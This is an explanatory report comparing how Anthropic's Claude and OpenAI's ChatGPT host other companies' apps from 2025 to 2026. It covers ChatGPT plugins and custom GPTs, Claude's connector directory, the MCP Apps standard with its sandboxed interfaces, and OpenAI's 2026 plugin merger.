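# Apps inside Claude and ChatGPT: how Anthropic and OpenAI compare as chat-based app platforms, 2025–2026

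## What are apps inside a chat assistant, and what came before them?

An app inside a chat assistant is another company's service that a person can use without leaving the conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had such apps since October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude has had them since January 2026. Both assistants are built on language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text.

A team lead who keeps her team's projects in Asana, a service for planning and assigning work, might ask Claude for a project plan. Any chat assistant can write one as a list, but with Asana connected, an Asana timeline appears in the conversation. She can edit it there, and her colleagues can find the resulting tasks in Asana. Anthropic introduced the feature in *Your favorite work tools are now interactive inside Claude* (2026), with these timelines as the first example and not having to switch tabs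 as the selling point.

### Reading, acting and showing

Announcements of such products tend to use one word for three different abilities. Slack, the workplace messaging service, has all three in Claude. Claude can read Slack conversations to find background for an answer, which changes nothing in Slack. It can also send a message, which affects other people as well as the user. The third ability, and the only one in which the service shows its own interface in the chat, is a formatted preview from Slack, added in January 2026, where the user can edit the draft message by hand before it is sent.

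An interface is useful even when the model can already read and act. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, the technical standard behind both companies' apps, gave the example of a database query that returns hundreds of rows. The model can summarise them, but a person who wants to sort the rows by revenue, narrow them to last week and then open row 47 has to type a new request each time and wait for each answer. They could do this faster in a table with clickable columns.

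An app can also have some of these abilities without the others. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) describes how Zillow, the American property site, shows homes for sale on a map inside ChatGPT. Browsing that map changes nothing in anybody's account. Other services can read and act but have no interface in the chat. OpenAI calls all of them apps, and its help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says users can search a service, take actions in it and use its maps or cards "depending on the app". A company's total of apps or connectors is therefore a poor guide to how many services have an interface in the chat.

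### The parts behind the timeline

The *host* is the program that runs the conversation and displays things in it, here the Claude app. Asana runs an *MCP server*, a program that connects its systems to assistants. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. It defines the format of the messages that the host and server exchange.

When the team lead connects Asana, the host fetches a list of available functions, called tools, from the server. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The host gives the model this list along with the conversation. If her request needs one of the tools, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs, such as a project title and some dates. The host passes the call to the server, which carries it out in Asana and sends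 back the result, and the model continues from there. The model never accesses Asana's database directly, and the programs that handle its requests can refuse them.

Because MCP is an open standard, Asana can write one server and offer it to every host that supports the protocol. OpenAI has adopted MCP, and its kit for app developers, the Apps SDK, extends Anthropic's protocol.

A *connector* is the part of this arrangement that the user sees. It is a catalogue entry that links Claude to the service once the user adds it. Anthropic uses the term, and OpenAI did too until December 2025.

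Most connections to a private account use OAuth, an authorisation standard. The host sends the team lead to Asana's own login page, so she doesn't type her Asana password into Claude. She signs in, reads what access Claude is requesting and approves it. Asana then issues the host a token, a string of characters that stands in for the password. The token covers only the access she approved, and she can revoke it later without changing her password. OpenAI describes much the same steps for ChatGPT, and treats installing an app and authorising it as separate decisions. Some apps need no individual sign-in, while Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar instead connect to ChatGPT with a special password that the user creates for one outside program.

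### ChatGPT plugins, 2023–2024

OpenAI first opened ChatGPT to other companies on 23 March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) named twelve of them, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack and Zapier. To make a plugin, a developer needed an API, a set of web addresses where one program can request data or functions from another. The developer then wrote a formal description of the API and a short file telling the model what the plugin was for. Users chose which plugins to switch on at the start of a conversation. ChatGPT added the documentation for those plugins to the model's input, and the model called the API when a request seemed to need it.

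A plugin could read data and take actions, but it could not display its own interface because the design covered only calls to a company's servers. OpenAI said it expected open standards to emerge for this kind of connection and presented its format as an early attempt at one. The following year, Anthropic released the standard that both companies use today.

According to a how-to guide from the MIT Sloan business school, ChatGPT users had to install each plugin from a store and then enable it for the session, with a maximum of three at a time. Some plugins also required a separate account on the plugin provider's website. Even with a plugin enabled, ChatGPT might answer without using it.

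Within about three months, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly conceded that plugins lacked "product-market fit", meaning that not enough people wanted them. The interview soon disappeared from the web, at OpenAI's request according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*, leaving only second-hand reports of the remark. In October 2025, Altman said on the record that plugins "didn't work", in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*.

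He did not say why. In 2023, the developer Matt Rickard sorted the possible reasons into two groups in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*. The idea could have been right but the technology too weak, since GPT-4, the model of the time, picked the wrong plugin or failed when a task needed several calls in a row. Or the idea itself may have been wrong. Rickard paraphrased Altman as saying that companies thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. If weak models were the problem, apps in an assistant should catch on as models improve, but if Altman's diagnosis was right, better models will not help.

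Rickard also complained that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't will struggle to steer a model there by typing. Simon Willison, also a developer, quoted this with approval in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*. He added that he used OpenAI's own browsing and code tools every day but had not kept using any outside company's plugin. These are two experienced users' impressions, with no usage figures behind them. Still, the complaint about clicks is specific, and an interface inside the chat addresses it more directly than the other complaints.

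OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum. In its closing message, OpenAI said the store had a little more than 1,000 plugins, fewer than the "thousands" that Gizmodo had reported. It said it was ending plugins because users and builders had widely adopted the replacement.

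### Custom GPTs and the GPT Store

That replacement was the custom GPT, which OpenAI announced at its first developer conference in November 2023. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for one purpose. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists its components as written instructions, sample opening questions, uploaded reference files and a choice of built-in features such as web search. A builder can also add "actions", which call an outside API, roughly as plugins did.

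People could make a GPT without writing code. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI emailed plugin developers shortly before Christmas 2023 and asked them to turn their plugins into GPTs. Several developers objected that plugins could do more. Gizmodo compared a plugin to an app connected to ChatGPT, and a GPT to a chatbot with particular knowledge and instructions. It also suggested that OpenAI may have had a security motive, because researchers had shown how to steal chat histories and personal data through plugins.

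The new format was a success by volume. Users had made more than 3 million GPTs within two months, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. The store opened to paying customers on 10 January 2024, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT Store, Team plan, eyes developer, enterprise traction* (2024) confirms. OpenAI promised a revenue programme for the first quarter of that year that would first pay American builders based on how much people used their GPTs.

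The store did not grow into a market. In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS* (2025) described an initial wave of interest, after which the store became largely a way for companies to build tools for their own staff, "with no clear way for developers to make money". Altman gave Stratechery a more favourable account the same week, saying that GPTs did work and got a surprising amount of use, but he too placed that use inside companies or in people's own workflows. People used GPTs to save and reuse a set of instructions, but outside businesses hoping to reach customers and earn money from them had little reason to invest. Altman was also cautious about the third attempt, saying "hopefully this works better and if it doesn't, we'll keep trying."

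OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create them. In affected Enterprise workspaces, creation ended on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI plans to retire GPTs on 11 December, or on 11 February 2027 for some government and deferred workspaces. Other plans follow the schedules in their own notices. OpenAI is encouraging GPT builders to move to a new format called plugins. Less than three years ago, it encouraged developers of its earlier plugins to build GPTs instead.

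### Claude's connector directory

Anthropic opened its catalogue of connectors in July 2025, a few months before OpenAI's third attempt. Users could browse it, add a service and let Claude read from that service or act in it. In January 2026, Anthropic added the services' own interfaces to the existing connectors. It has so far not had to close one system and ask developers to rebuild for the next, but it also started later than OpenAI, with MCP already in place.

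*New connectors in Claude for everyday life* announced that Anthropic was extending the directory from workplace tools to services such as Spotify and Uber. The directory had grown to over 200 connectors by then. The company reported that people often use several connectors in one conversation, and gave the example of a product manager who pulls figures from Amplitude, an analytics service, has them made into a slide deck in Canva and posts the link in Asana. In 2023, Rickard had found GPT-4 too unreliable to complete this kind of chain. The example supports the view that weak models were the earlier obstacle but does not prove it, because Anthropic did not report how often people attempt such chains or how often the chains succeed.

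### The names and their dates

The terms have changed faster than the products they describe. OpenAI renamed its connectors "apps" in December 2025 and replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory in July 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. An app is still the link to a service, while a plugin is now a package that can hold apps, "skills" (written instructions that tell the model how to do a task), or both. "Plugin" gained another use in August 2026, when OpenAI proposed a standard for sharing these packages between different companies' products, as reported in 9to5Mac's *GPT-5 turning one as OpenAI shares new Agent Plugins standard* (2026).

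Anthropic has been more consistent, though it also revised its wording. On launch day in January 2026, Anthropic told users in a post to look for apps marked "interactive". It later edited the post, which became *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026). Journalists had meanwhile chosen their own name, as in The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Asana, Figma, Slack, and more tools directly into Claude*.

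| Name | Who uses it | Dates | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin (first sense) | OpenAI | March 2023 to April 2024 | Link from ChatGPT to a company's API, with no interface of its own |
| GPT, or custom GPT | OpenAI | From November 2023; retirement under way in late 2026 | Version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose |
| Connector (in ChatGPT) | OpenAI | Until 18 December 2025 | Link to an outside service; now an "app" |
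| Connector (in Claude) | Anthropic | In the directory since July 2025 | Link between Claude and an outside service |
| App (in ChatGPT) | OpenAI | From 6 October 2025; includes the former connectors from 18 December 2025 | Outside service usable in ChatGPT, with or without an interface |
| MCP Apps | Model Context Protocol | From January 2026 | Extension of MCP that lets a server supply an interface |
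| Interactive connector | Anthropic | For the feature of 26 January 2026; wording added later | Connector that also shows the service's interface in Claude |
| Interactive app (in Claude) | The Decoder | January 2026 | Press name for an interactive connector |
| Plugin (second sense) | OpenAI | From 26 March 2026 in Codex, its coding tool; ChatGPT directory from 9 July 2026 | Installable package of skills, apps or both |
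| Agent Plugins | 9to5Mac, reporting OpenAI's term | From August 2026 | Open standard for using such packages across products |
| Plugin extension | OpenAI | From 29 September 2026 | Panel, sidebar view or file viewer that a plugin adds to ChatGPT |

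## How does another company's interface appear inside a conversation?

The interface is a web page supplied by the outside company's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Claude or ChatGPT displays the page in an isolated frame inside the conversation. Both assistants support MCP Apps, the MCP extension that defines how this works. ChatGPT first used its own system, starting in October 2025, and still supports parts of it, so a developer who wants one app to work in both assistants has to know which features both support.

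For example, an employee has connected her company's analytics service to the assistant and asks how sales went in 2026. A chart of all regions appears. She clicks on Europe, the chart changes, and she types a question about what she sees. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps*, an introduction for developers, has a similar example in which the user clicks regions on a map to get more detail without typing further requests.

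### What the server declares in advance

In the list of tools that the host fetches from the server, the entry for the chart might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "show_sales",
  "description": "Show a year's sales as an interactive chart",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "year": { "type": "integer" } }
  },
  "_meta": {
    "ui": {
      "resourceUri": "ui://sales/chart",
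      "visibility": ["model", "app"]
    }
  }
}
```

- `name`, `description` and `inputSchema` are the parts that every MCP tool has. The only input here is a year, which must be a whole number.
- `_meta` holds extra information for the host, and `ui` is the part of it that belongs to MCP Apps.
- `resourceUri` is the address of the page that will display the result. It starts with `ui://` instead of `https://` because the host requests the page from the MCP server, not from a website.
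- `visibility` lists who may call the tool. "Model" is the language model and "app" is the page. Both are allowed by default, so the developer could leave this line out.

The click on Europe needs another tool, `get_region_sales`, which returns the figures for one region. If the developer sets its `visibility` to `["app"]`, the host leaves the tool out of the list it gives the model, and only the page can call it. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* recommends this for refresh buttons and similar controls, which would otherwise clutter the model's context, the text it works from.

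The server also declares the page, with its `ui://` address and the content type `text/html;profile=mcp-app`. HTML, the language of ordinary web pages, is the only format that MCP Apps supports so far. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the specification of MCP Apps, postpones the option of letting a server point to an existing website instead, because of concerns about reviewing such a site, taking screenshots of it and making its contents visible to the model.

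Some hosts cannot display interfaces. A host that can display them lists `io.modelcontextprotocol/ui` among its capabilities, and the server should check for this entry before offering the chart. If the entry is missing, the server offers a text-only version of the tool, and the employee reads her sales figures as a paragraph or a list.

### From the request to the chart

The model writes a tool call for `show_sales` with the year 2026, and the host passes it to the server. The host also fetches the page at `ui://sales/chart`, unless it already has, and loads it in an iframe. An iframe is a standard browser element that displays one web page inside another, and many sites use it to embed videos and maps.

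The page and the host communicate through postMessage, a browser function for sending messages between pages that cannot otherwise reach each other. The messages are in JSON-RPC, a format in which one program sends a numbered request naming a function and its inputs, and the other returns a result with the same number. MCP already uses JSON-RPC between host and server, so the page can send some of the same messages, such as `tools/call`, and the host can log them in the same way.

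The page first sends the host a `ui/initialize` message. The host replies with details such as the colour theme, the user's language and the space available, and the page confirms that it is ready. The host waits for this confirmation before sending the inputs of the tool call, here the year. It then sends the result once the server has returned it, and the page draws the chart from that result.

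A result can have three parts. `content` is text for the model, such as the year's total. `structuredContent` is data for the page, such as monthly figures for every region. `_meta` holds anything else the page needs. A server can therefore send the page thousands of figures without filling the model's context with them.

### When the user clicks

When the employee clicks on Europe, the page sends the host a `tools/call` message for `get_region_sales`. The host checks that the page is allowed to call this tool, forwards the call to the server and returns the figures to the page, which redraws the chart. The model isn't involved, so she doesn't have to wait for it to respond. If the page already had the European figures, it could redraw the chart without contacting the host.

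But the model also has no record of the click. If she now types "Why did sales fall in March?", it may answer about all regions. The page can prevent this by calling `updateModelContext`, a function in the MCP Apps developer kit:

```js
await app.updateModelContext({
  content: [{ type: "text", text: "The user filtered the chart to Europe." }],
});
```

The host stores this note and adds it to the model's context for her next message. Each new note replaces the old one, so if she clicks through five regions, the model should receive only the last note. For a button such as "Explain this drop", the page can instead send `ui/message`, which posts a message in the chat and prompts the model to reply.

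Developers have to write these updates themselves. Under the specification, a page's tool call goes to the server and back, and the page has to send a separate update or message to inform the model. If the developer forgets to include one, the employee and the assistant can end up discussing different charts. Some accounts of the standard make this requirement easy to miss. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026), a report on a keynote by the specification's lead authors, Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef, describes every click as going to the host and back through the model, which would keep the model aware of all the user's actions.

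Typing can be more awkward than clicking. If the employee types "Show me only Europe", the model calls the chart tool again and the host replaces the existing chart with a new one. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this as disruptive in dense applications such as Google Analytics dashboards. In April 2026, the developers of the standard were exploring a proposal called App Tools, which would let the model operate the interface already on screen.

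OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* recommends reducing the problem by fetching data with some tools and displaying it with another. Its example is a property search that can filter by price and number of bedrooms but not by school zone. The model runs a broad search, works out which homes are in the right zone and calls the display tool with only those homes. The interface appears once, and the property company doesn't need to build a school-zone filter.

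Before the host removes an interface, it notifies the page and should wait for a reply, so the page can save unfinished work. But MCP Apps has no standard way to restore the page's state afterwards, so the employee will lose her Europe filter unless the developer has saved it elsewhere, such as on the service's server.

### What the page cannot do

The chart is another company's code running inside the assistant, so the host has to limit what it can reach. The browser places a set of restrictions on the iframe, called a sandbox, which stops the page from reading the surrounding conversation or the host's cookies, which keep the user signed in. The sandbox also stops the page from redirecting the whole tab to another site. Hosts that run in a browser must also put a second frame between the chat and the page and load it from a different web address, because browsers use addresses to decide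 which pages may access one another. A page that needs the camera, microphone, location or clipboard has to request it, and the host can refuse.

A content security policy limits the page's network connections to a list of permitted addresses, which the browser enforces. If the server declares none, the page cannot contact any outside address and has to get its data through the host. If the chart has a background map from a mapping company, the developer adds that company's address. The host may remove addresses from the list but may not add any. The policy offers little protection against the app's own developer, who can list their own server and have the page send it anything the employee types into the chart.

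Because the server must declare its pages in advance, the host can inspect the chart's page when the employee connects the service, before any tool runs. The host can also store a digital fingerprint of the page to detect later changes. In MCP-UI, an earlier system by Salomon and Yosef, the server sent the page along with each result. That was easier for developers, but the host had no page to review until a tool had run. Even an advance review can miss something, because a page may load scripts from a declared address, whose owner can change them later.

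Every tool call that a page makes goes through the host, which can log it, block it or ask the user to approve it. These calls follow "the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call", according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on that year's release candidate. The specification makes approval optional, so the user may not see a prompt. Since May 2026, if a tool needs approval, ChatGPT has also withheld the call's inputs from the page until the user approves the call.

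None of this stops a page from displaying false information or a fake login form.

### How competitors came to share a standard

MCP originally carried text and data and had no standard way to send an interface. Salomon started MCP-UI to find out what sending one would take, and companies including Postman, Shopify and Hugging Face adopted it. The idea struggled to win support at an early summit, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Four days after the summit, OpenAI released its Apps SDK, and interest grew.

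The Apps SDK used MCP to connect ChatGPT to a service's server and added OpenAI's own fields and functions for the interface. Developers now had two similar but incompatible systems. On 21 November 2025, MCP-UI's creators and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed a common one (Model Context Protocol, 2025). They used MCP's procedure for changes, the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), and the proposal was numbered SEP-1865.

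The design draws on both MCP-UI and the Apps SDK. MCP-UI had developed the two-way communication between page and host, and the link from a tool to a predeclared page corresponds to the Apps SDK field `openai/outputTemplate`. Salomon and colleagues rejected the approach behind `window.openai`, the object through which a page in ChatGPT calls the host's functions, because each host would have to insert its own version into every page. They used MCP's existing message format instead. They also combined two OpenAI fields about who may call a tool into one, `visibility`. Some names changed again before the release, so code from November 2025 may contain the outdated field `ui/resourceUri` or content type `text/html+mcp`.

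MCP Apps became the protocol's first official extension on 26 January 2026. Its authors said they cooperated to spare developers from maintaining a separate version for each host. The two companies probably also had commercial reasons to cooperate, since both depend on outside developers. By building on MCP, OpenAI could attract services that already had MCP servers and only needed to add an interface. Anthropic gained a format close to the one developers were using to reach ChatGPT's users, who numbered more than 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI. The companies can still compete on their models, directories and payment systems.

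Claude supported MCP Apps on the web and desktop from launch day. ChatGPT's start date is less certain. The Model Context Protocol launch post listed ChatGPT as "starting this week", but an earlier sentence in the post included it among the products that had already shipped support. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* lists MCP Apps compatibility under February 2026, without giving a day. The launch was on a Monday, so that week ended on Sunday 1 February. Either OpenAI was slightly late or it recorded the change some days after making it, and February is the safer date to cite.

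### The July 2026 specification

MCP Apps became official before MCP had a formal process for extensions, which the July 2026 specification introduced. Each extension now has a unique identifier, its own maintainers and version numbers separate from the core protocol's. Hosts and servers list the extensions they support. MCP Apps can therefore change without a new version of the whole protocol, and programs with no screen can ignore it. The maintainers finished a release candidate of the specification on 21 May, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the final version on 28 July. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said support was rolling out across Claude's products.

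A larger change affects how servers handle traffic. Previously, a host and a server began with a handshake and then kept a session open. A service that ran several copies of its server had to send all of a session's requests to the same copy or let the copies share session records. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the handshake and the session. Every request now includes the protocol version and the host's capabilities, so an analytics service can send the click on Europe to any copy of its server. If the service needs to keep track of something between calls, it can issue an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. The change affects only the connection to the server, so the page and the host still begin with `ui/initialize`.

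Developers have to rewrite any part of their servers that relied on sessions. The maintainers don't intend such breaking changes to become normal, and they now promise at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it. The promise covers only the protocol, so OpenAI and Anthropic can still withdraw features of their own products sooner.

### What is still specific to ChatGPT

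OpenAI now advises developers to start with MCP Apps and to use `window.openai` only for features that the standard lacks. Its older names for the shared features still work in ChatGPT:

| Purpose | OpenAI's older name | Standard replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Link a tool to its page | `openai/outputTemplate` | `ui.resourceUri` |
| Set who may call a tool | `openai/widgetAccessible` and `openai/visibility` | `ui.visibility` |
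| List addresses the page may contact | `openai/widgetCSP`, in part | `ui.csp` |
| Give the page its own web address | `openai/widgetDomain` | `ui.domain` |
| Send the tool's inputs to the page | `window.openai.toolInput` | `ui/notifications/tool-input` |
| Send the tool's result to the page | `window.openai.toolOutput` | `ui/notifications/tool-result` |
| Call a tool from the page | `window.openai.callTool` | `tools/call` |
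| Post a message in the chat | `window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage` | `ui/message` |

OpenAI deprecated `openai/visibility` in July 2026. Developers could use this field to hide a tool from the model, but it did not specify whether the page could still call the tool.

OpenAI's *Reference* also lists functions and fields with no replacement in the standard:

- `requestCheckout` opens ChatGPT's own payment sheet. It is in private beta for selected marketplaces.
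- `uploadFile`, `selectFiles` and `getFileDownloadUrl` let a page work with files in ChatGPT.
- `requestModal` opens a pop-up window, and `requestClose` closes the interface.
- `widgetState` and `setWidgetState` preserve details such as a selected region when ChatGPT displays the same interface again.
- Several `openai/` fields cover smaller matters, such as the status text that appears while a tool runs, or which of a tool's inputs are files.
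- `redirect_domains`, a part of `openai/widgetCSP`, lists trusted sites that the page may open with OpenAI's link function.

ChatGPT also attaches `openai/` fields of its own to tool calls, including an anonymised user identifier and the user's approximate location.

The standard may add some of these features. Model Context Protocol's *Migrating from OpenAI Apps SDK to MCP Apps SDK* marks pop-up windows and file uploads as "Not yet implemented". It also lists features that MCP Apps has added, such as notifying the page when the host cancels a tool call. But OpenAI has kept extending ChatGPT separately. In March 2026, after adopting the standard, it added the file library functions, and in September it launched plugin extensions, with their sidebar entries and file viewers.

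### Does one app run everywhere?

According to the launch post, developers could reach several widely used hosts "without writing a single line of client-specific code". The Agentic AI Foundation made the same claim three months later, but gave no results from running the same apps in different hosts. In theory, the claim holds for the sales chart, because the example uses only messages defined in the standard. But the two companies' documentation differs in ways that could affect even an app this simple.

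The most surprising difference concerns `structuredContent`, the part of a result that holds the chart's figures. According to the specification, hosts do not add it to the model's context, but OpenAI says the model in ChatGPT reads it word for word. A developer who follows the specification and puts thousands of sales figures there would fill up the model's context in ChatGPT and show the model data meant only for the page. Putting such data in `_meta` avoids the problem, because both documents reserve that part for the page.

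Claude and ChatGPT also use different web addresses for these pages. Some services accept data requests only from addresses they have approved, so Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* explains how a page can have a fixed address of its own, in a format the host determines. In the specification's examples, Claude's addresses end in `claudemcpcontent.com` and ChatGPT's in `oaiusercontent.com`. If the chart fetches figures directly from a service that restricts requests this way, the developer has to set up both addresses. OpenAI also requires a dedicated address for every plugin with an interface submitted to its directory, although the standard makes it optional.

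The standard also leaves many decisions to the host, such as whether to allow a full-screen view or draw a border around the page. It includes a common set of names for colours and fonts so that a page can match the assistant around it. ChatGPT began supplying these only in May 2026, about three months after OpenAI listed compatibility. Hosts can also limit how often a page requests new data. nanohub-mcp's *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)*, a guide for app builders, describes one smaller host that reuses identical results for about five seconds, and for minutes when the user has switched to another tab. A live sales chart could be out of date on that host even if its code is correct.

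Some developers handle such differences with an additional layer of software. Skybridge, a framework for building these apps, detects which host is running the page. It uses the standard messages everywhere and `window.openai` only for features unique to ChatGPT. Its makers have an interest in emphasising the differences, but OpenAI similarly advises developers to test for each feature they need, rather than check the host's name, and to provide an alternative where the feature is missing.

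How much extra work this takes depends on the app. The sales chart needs little beyond careful placement of its data and perhaps a second web address. A shop that relies on ChatGPT's payment sheet needs a different checkout for Claude. OpenAI recommends that shops link to a checkout page on their own website, which can work in both assistants because the standard includes a message for opening links.

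## What did OpenAI launch in ChatGPT, and how has it changed?

OpenAI launched apps in ChatGPT on 6 October 2025 with seven services, whose interfaces appeared inside the conversation. It has since made two large changes. In July 2026 it began distributing apps inside packages called plugins, and in September it let plugins open from ChatGPT's sidebar as well as inside a message. Apps that people connected before July still work. The interface, which was the new feature in 2025, is now an optional part of a plugin.

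### The launch of October 2025

A user could start an app by putting its name at the beginning of a message, as in OpenAI's example, "Spotify, make a playlist for my party this Friday." ChatGPT could also suggest an app, so someone talking about buying a home might get an offer to browse listings in Zillow. The first time a person used an app, ChatGPT asked them to connect it and told them what data the app might receive.

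The interface can take several forms. In the developer documentation, OpenAI's *Plugins*, the advice is to choose the smallest one that does the job:

- An *inline card* sits in the conversation and shows one result, a confirmation or a few buttons. A row of cards, called a carousel, lets the user choose between similar items.
- *Fullscreen* gives more room to maps, editing tools and detailed browsing. ChatGPT's message box stays on screen, so the user can keep typing requests.
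- *Picture-in-picture* keeps a game, video or live session visible while the conversation continues.

One of the launch examples was a Coursera lesson, where the student could ask ChatGPT to explain something in the video while watching it.

Apps were available to logged-in users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, but not in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The seven services started in English, in countries where they already operated. Other developers could build and test apps but could not yet publish them.

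OpenAI told users that they could combine familiar things such as maps and playlists with conversation, and that apps would appear when they were useful. It said developers would be able to reach more than 800 million ChatGPT users. That figure included Europeans who did not have apps yet, so the audience on launch day was smaller. OpenAI did not estimate how many people would want to use an app.

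Reporters disagreed about how much the launch mattered. TechRadar's *ChatGPT gets apps* said ChatGPT was becoming a "conversational app store", with potentially huge consequences. Every's *Vibe Check* (2025), a newsletter review of the whole conference, called the event a solid day but asked in its subtitle where the vision was.

### When Europe got access

OpenAI said at launch that it expected to bring apps to EU users soon, but gave no reason for the delay. The Standard's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT app integration feature* noted that Europe has stricter rules for AI tools that use a lot of data, which is a plausible explanation that OpenAI did not confirm.

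OpenAI does not appear to have announced the end of the exclusion, so it is harder to date than the start. In early December 2025, OpenAI's help page *Apps in ChatGPT and the Apps SDK* still listed apps as available only to users outside the EU. It did not mention Switzerland or the UK, so either people there already had access or OpenAI was using "EU" loosely. On 18 December, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that apps were available to all logged-in users, with differences by plan and region, and no longer named Europe as an exception. Most European users therefore probably got access in mid-December.

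There is better evidence for July 2026, when OpenAI opened its Plugin Directory. That day, it barred users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK from publishing websites made with ChatGPT, but it listed no such limit for the directory. Individual features can still reach Europe later than other regions.

### Workplaces, a directory and a new name

On 13 November 2025, OpenAI extended apps to its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans as a preview, as it had promised at launch. Apps were on by default for Business customers, but an administrator had to enable them for Enterprise and Edu. ChatGPT could suggest an enabled app to employees who had never connected it.

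OpenAI had said in October that apps from 11 more partners would arrive later in the year, but its help page in early December listed nine apps, only two more than at launch.

On 17 December, OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) invited any developer to submit an app for review, along with details of its MCP server, testing instructions and a list of countries where it should be available. The first approved apps were due in the new year. Users got a directory where they could browse featured apps or search for others, and developers could link to their app's directory page from their own websites. Users could also call a connected app by typing @ and its name.

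OpenAI wanted apps to help people "move from ideas to action" and to create a market for developers. At the October launch, it presented app suggestions as a working feature, but in December it said it was experimenting with ways to show relevant apps based on the conversation, a person's preferences and how people used each app.

A day later, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was renaming connectors to apps. Its reason was that users could now manage all their tools in one place. The change also meant that services without an interface in the chat counted as apps.

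Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026), published on 30 March and based on interviews with app makers, counted more than 300 integrations but called the start "sluggish". Users had trouble finding the apps, and the partner companies had limited what the apps could do. Four days earlier, OpenAI had made a small change to the apps' visibility on phones by starting to move the Apps entry, along with some other features, to a bar above the user's chats.

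The clearest progress that month was in the actions ChatGPT could take in other services, rather than in what the apps could display. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the Google and Microsoft apps gained "write actions" on 13 March, which let ChatGPT draft an email or create a spreadsheet once an administrator had enabled them. Updated apps for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox followed on 27 March, and existing users had to reconnect to get the new functions.

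### Plugins begin in Codex

The plugin format that later replaced the app directory came from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 26 March 2026, OpenAI launched a curated plugin directory in Codex. Each plugin could combine skills, app connections and MCP server settings. OpenAI said plugins would make it easier to share one setup across projects or teams.

Connecting the Slack app gives the model access to a team's messages, but not instructions for writing that team's status reports. Someone has to give those instructions in every new conversation or save them once as a skill. A plugin bundles the skill with the Slack app, so a colleague can install both in one step.

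Plugins soon reached people who do not write software. From 21 May, Business customers could share their own plugins with colleagues. On 2 June, OpenAI began releasing plugins for six kinds of work, including sales, product design and investment banking. These included skills, app connections and suggested first requests. The same release added 66 plugins that each connected a single service. The old app controls still applied, so a plugin might be unavailable if an administrator had turned off an app it relied on.

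OpenAI now had two catalogues with many of the same services in them, one in ChatGPT and one in Codex.

### The merger of July 2026

Reporters expected a merger before it happened. On 8 June, Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026) described a "superapp" that would combine agents, coding and apps and could reach ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users as soon as the next day. Tech Times saw it mainly as an attempt to control shopping through AI agents.

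The release came a month later, on 9 July, and was mostly about office work. Its main new product was ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses a person's files and connected apps to carry out longer tasks and produce finished documents, spreadsheets or reports. A new desktop program put ordinary chat, Work and Codex side by side. OpenAI also replaced the App Directory with the Plugin Directory, which served all three.

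OpenAI's release notes give little explanation for that last change, beyond saying that plugins can package skills and apps for specific workflows. Alpic, the company behind the Skybridge framework, gave a fuller explanation in its article *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*. Alpic reported that OpenAI had combined the ChatGPT and Codex teams in May so that people could talk, write code, manage files and use outside tools in one place. It saw the plugins as a sign of how hard OpenAI was pushing for business customers. Alpic sells tools for building such apps, so it benefits from interest in them, but its reading fits the July release better than the earlier reading about shopping does.

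#### What a plugin contains

OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the help page as it stood in late November 2026, has the example of a plugin called Project Updates. It collects a team's progress from Slack and from Linear, a service for tracking software projects, and drafts a weekly report. A plugin like this can have four kinds of parts:

- *Skills* hold the instructions. Here, a skill tells the model to follow the team's report template.
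- *Apps* are the connections to Slack and Linear, which may still need separate authorisation.
- *App templates* are unfinished connections that a company's administrator completes, for instance with the address of the company's own database server.
- *Extensions* let the user work with a service's interface in other parts of ChatGPT. OpenAI added these in September.

Most of these parts are optional. Some plugins contain only skills and don't connect to anything, while a healthcare plugin released in September combines nine apps for searching public medical data. A service's interface in the chat is also optional, and OpenAI tells developers to keep their tools useful without one.

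More people can also build for ChatGPT now. In October 2025, building an app took a developer, but a user can now describe a plugin, such as Project Updates, to a tool called Plugin Creator, which builds it from skills and existing apps. In a workplace, the new plugin is private until its maker shares it.

#### What happened to existing apps

For users, mostly the name and location changed. OpenAI said existing app connections were unaffected, so nobody had to sign in to Slack again because of the merger.

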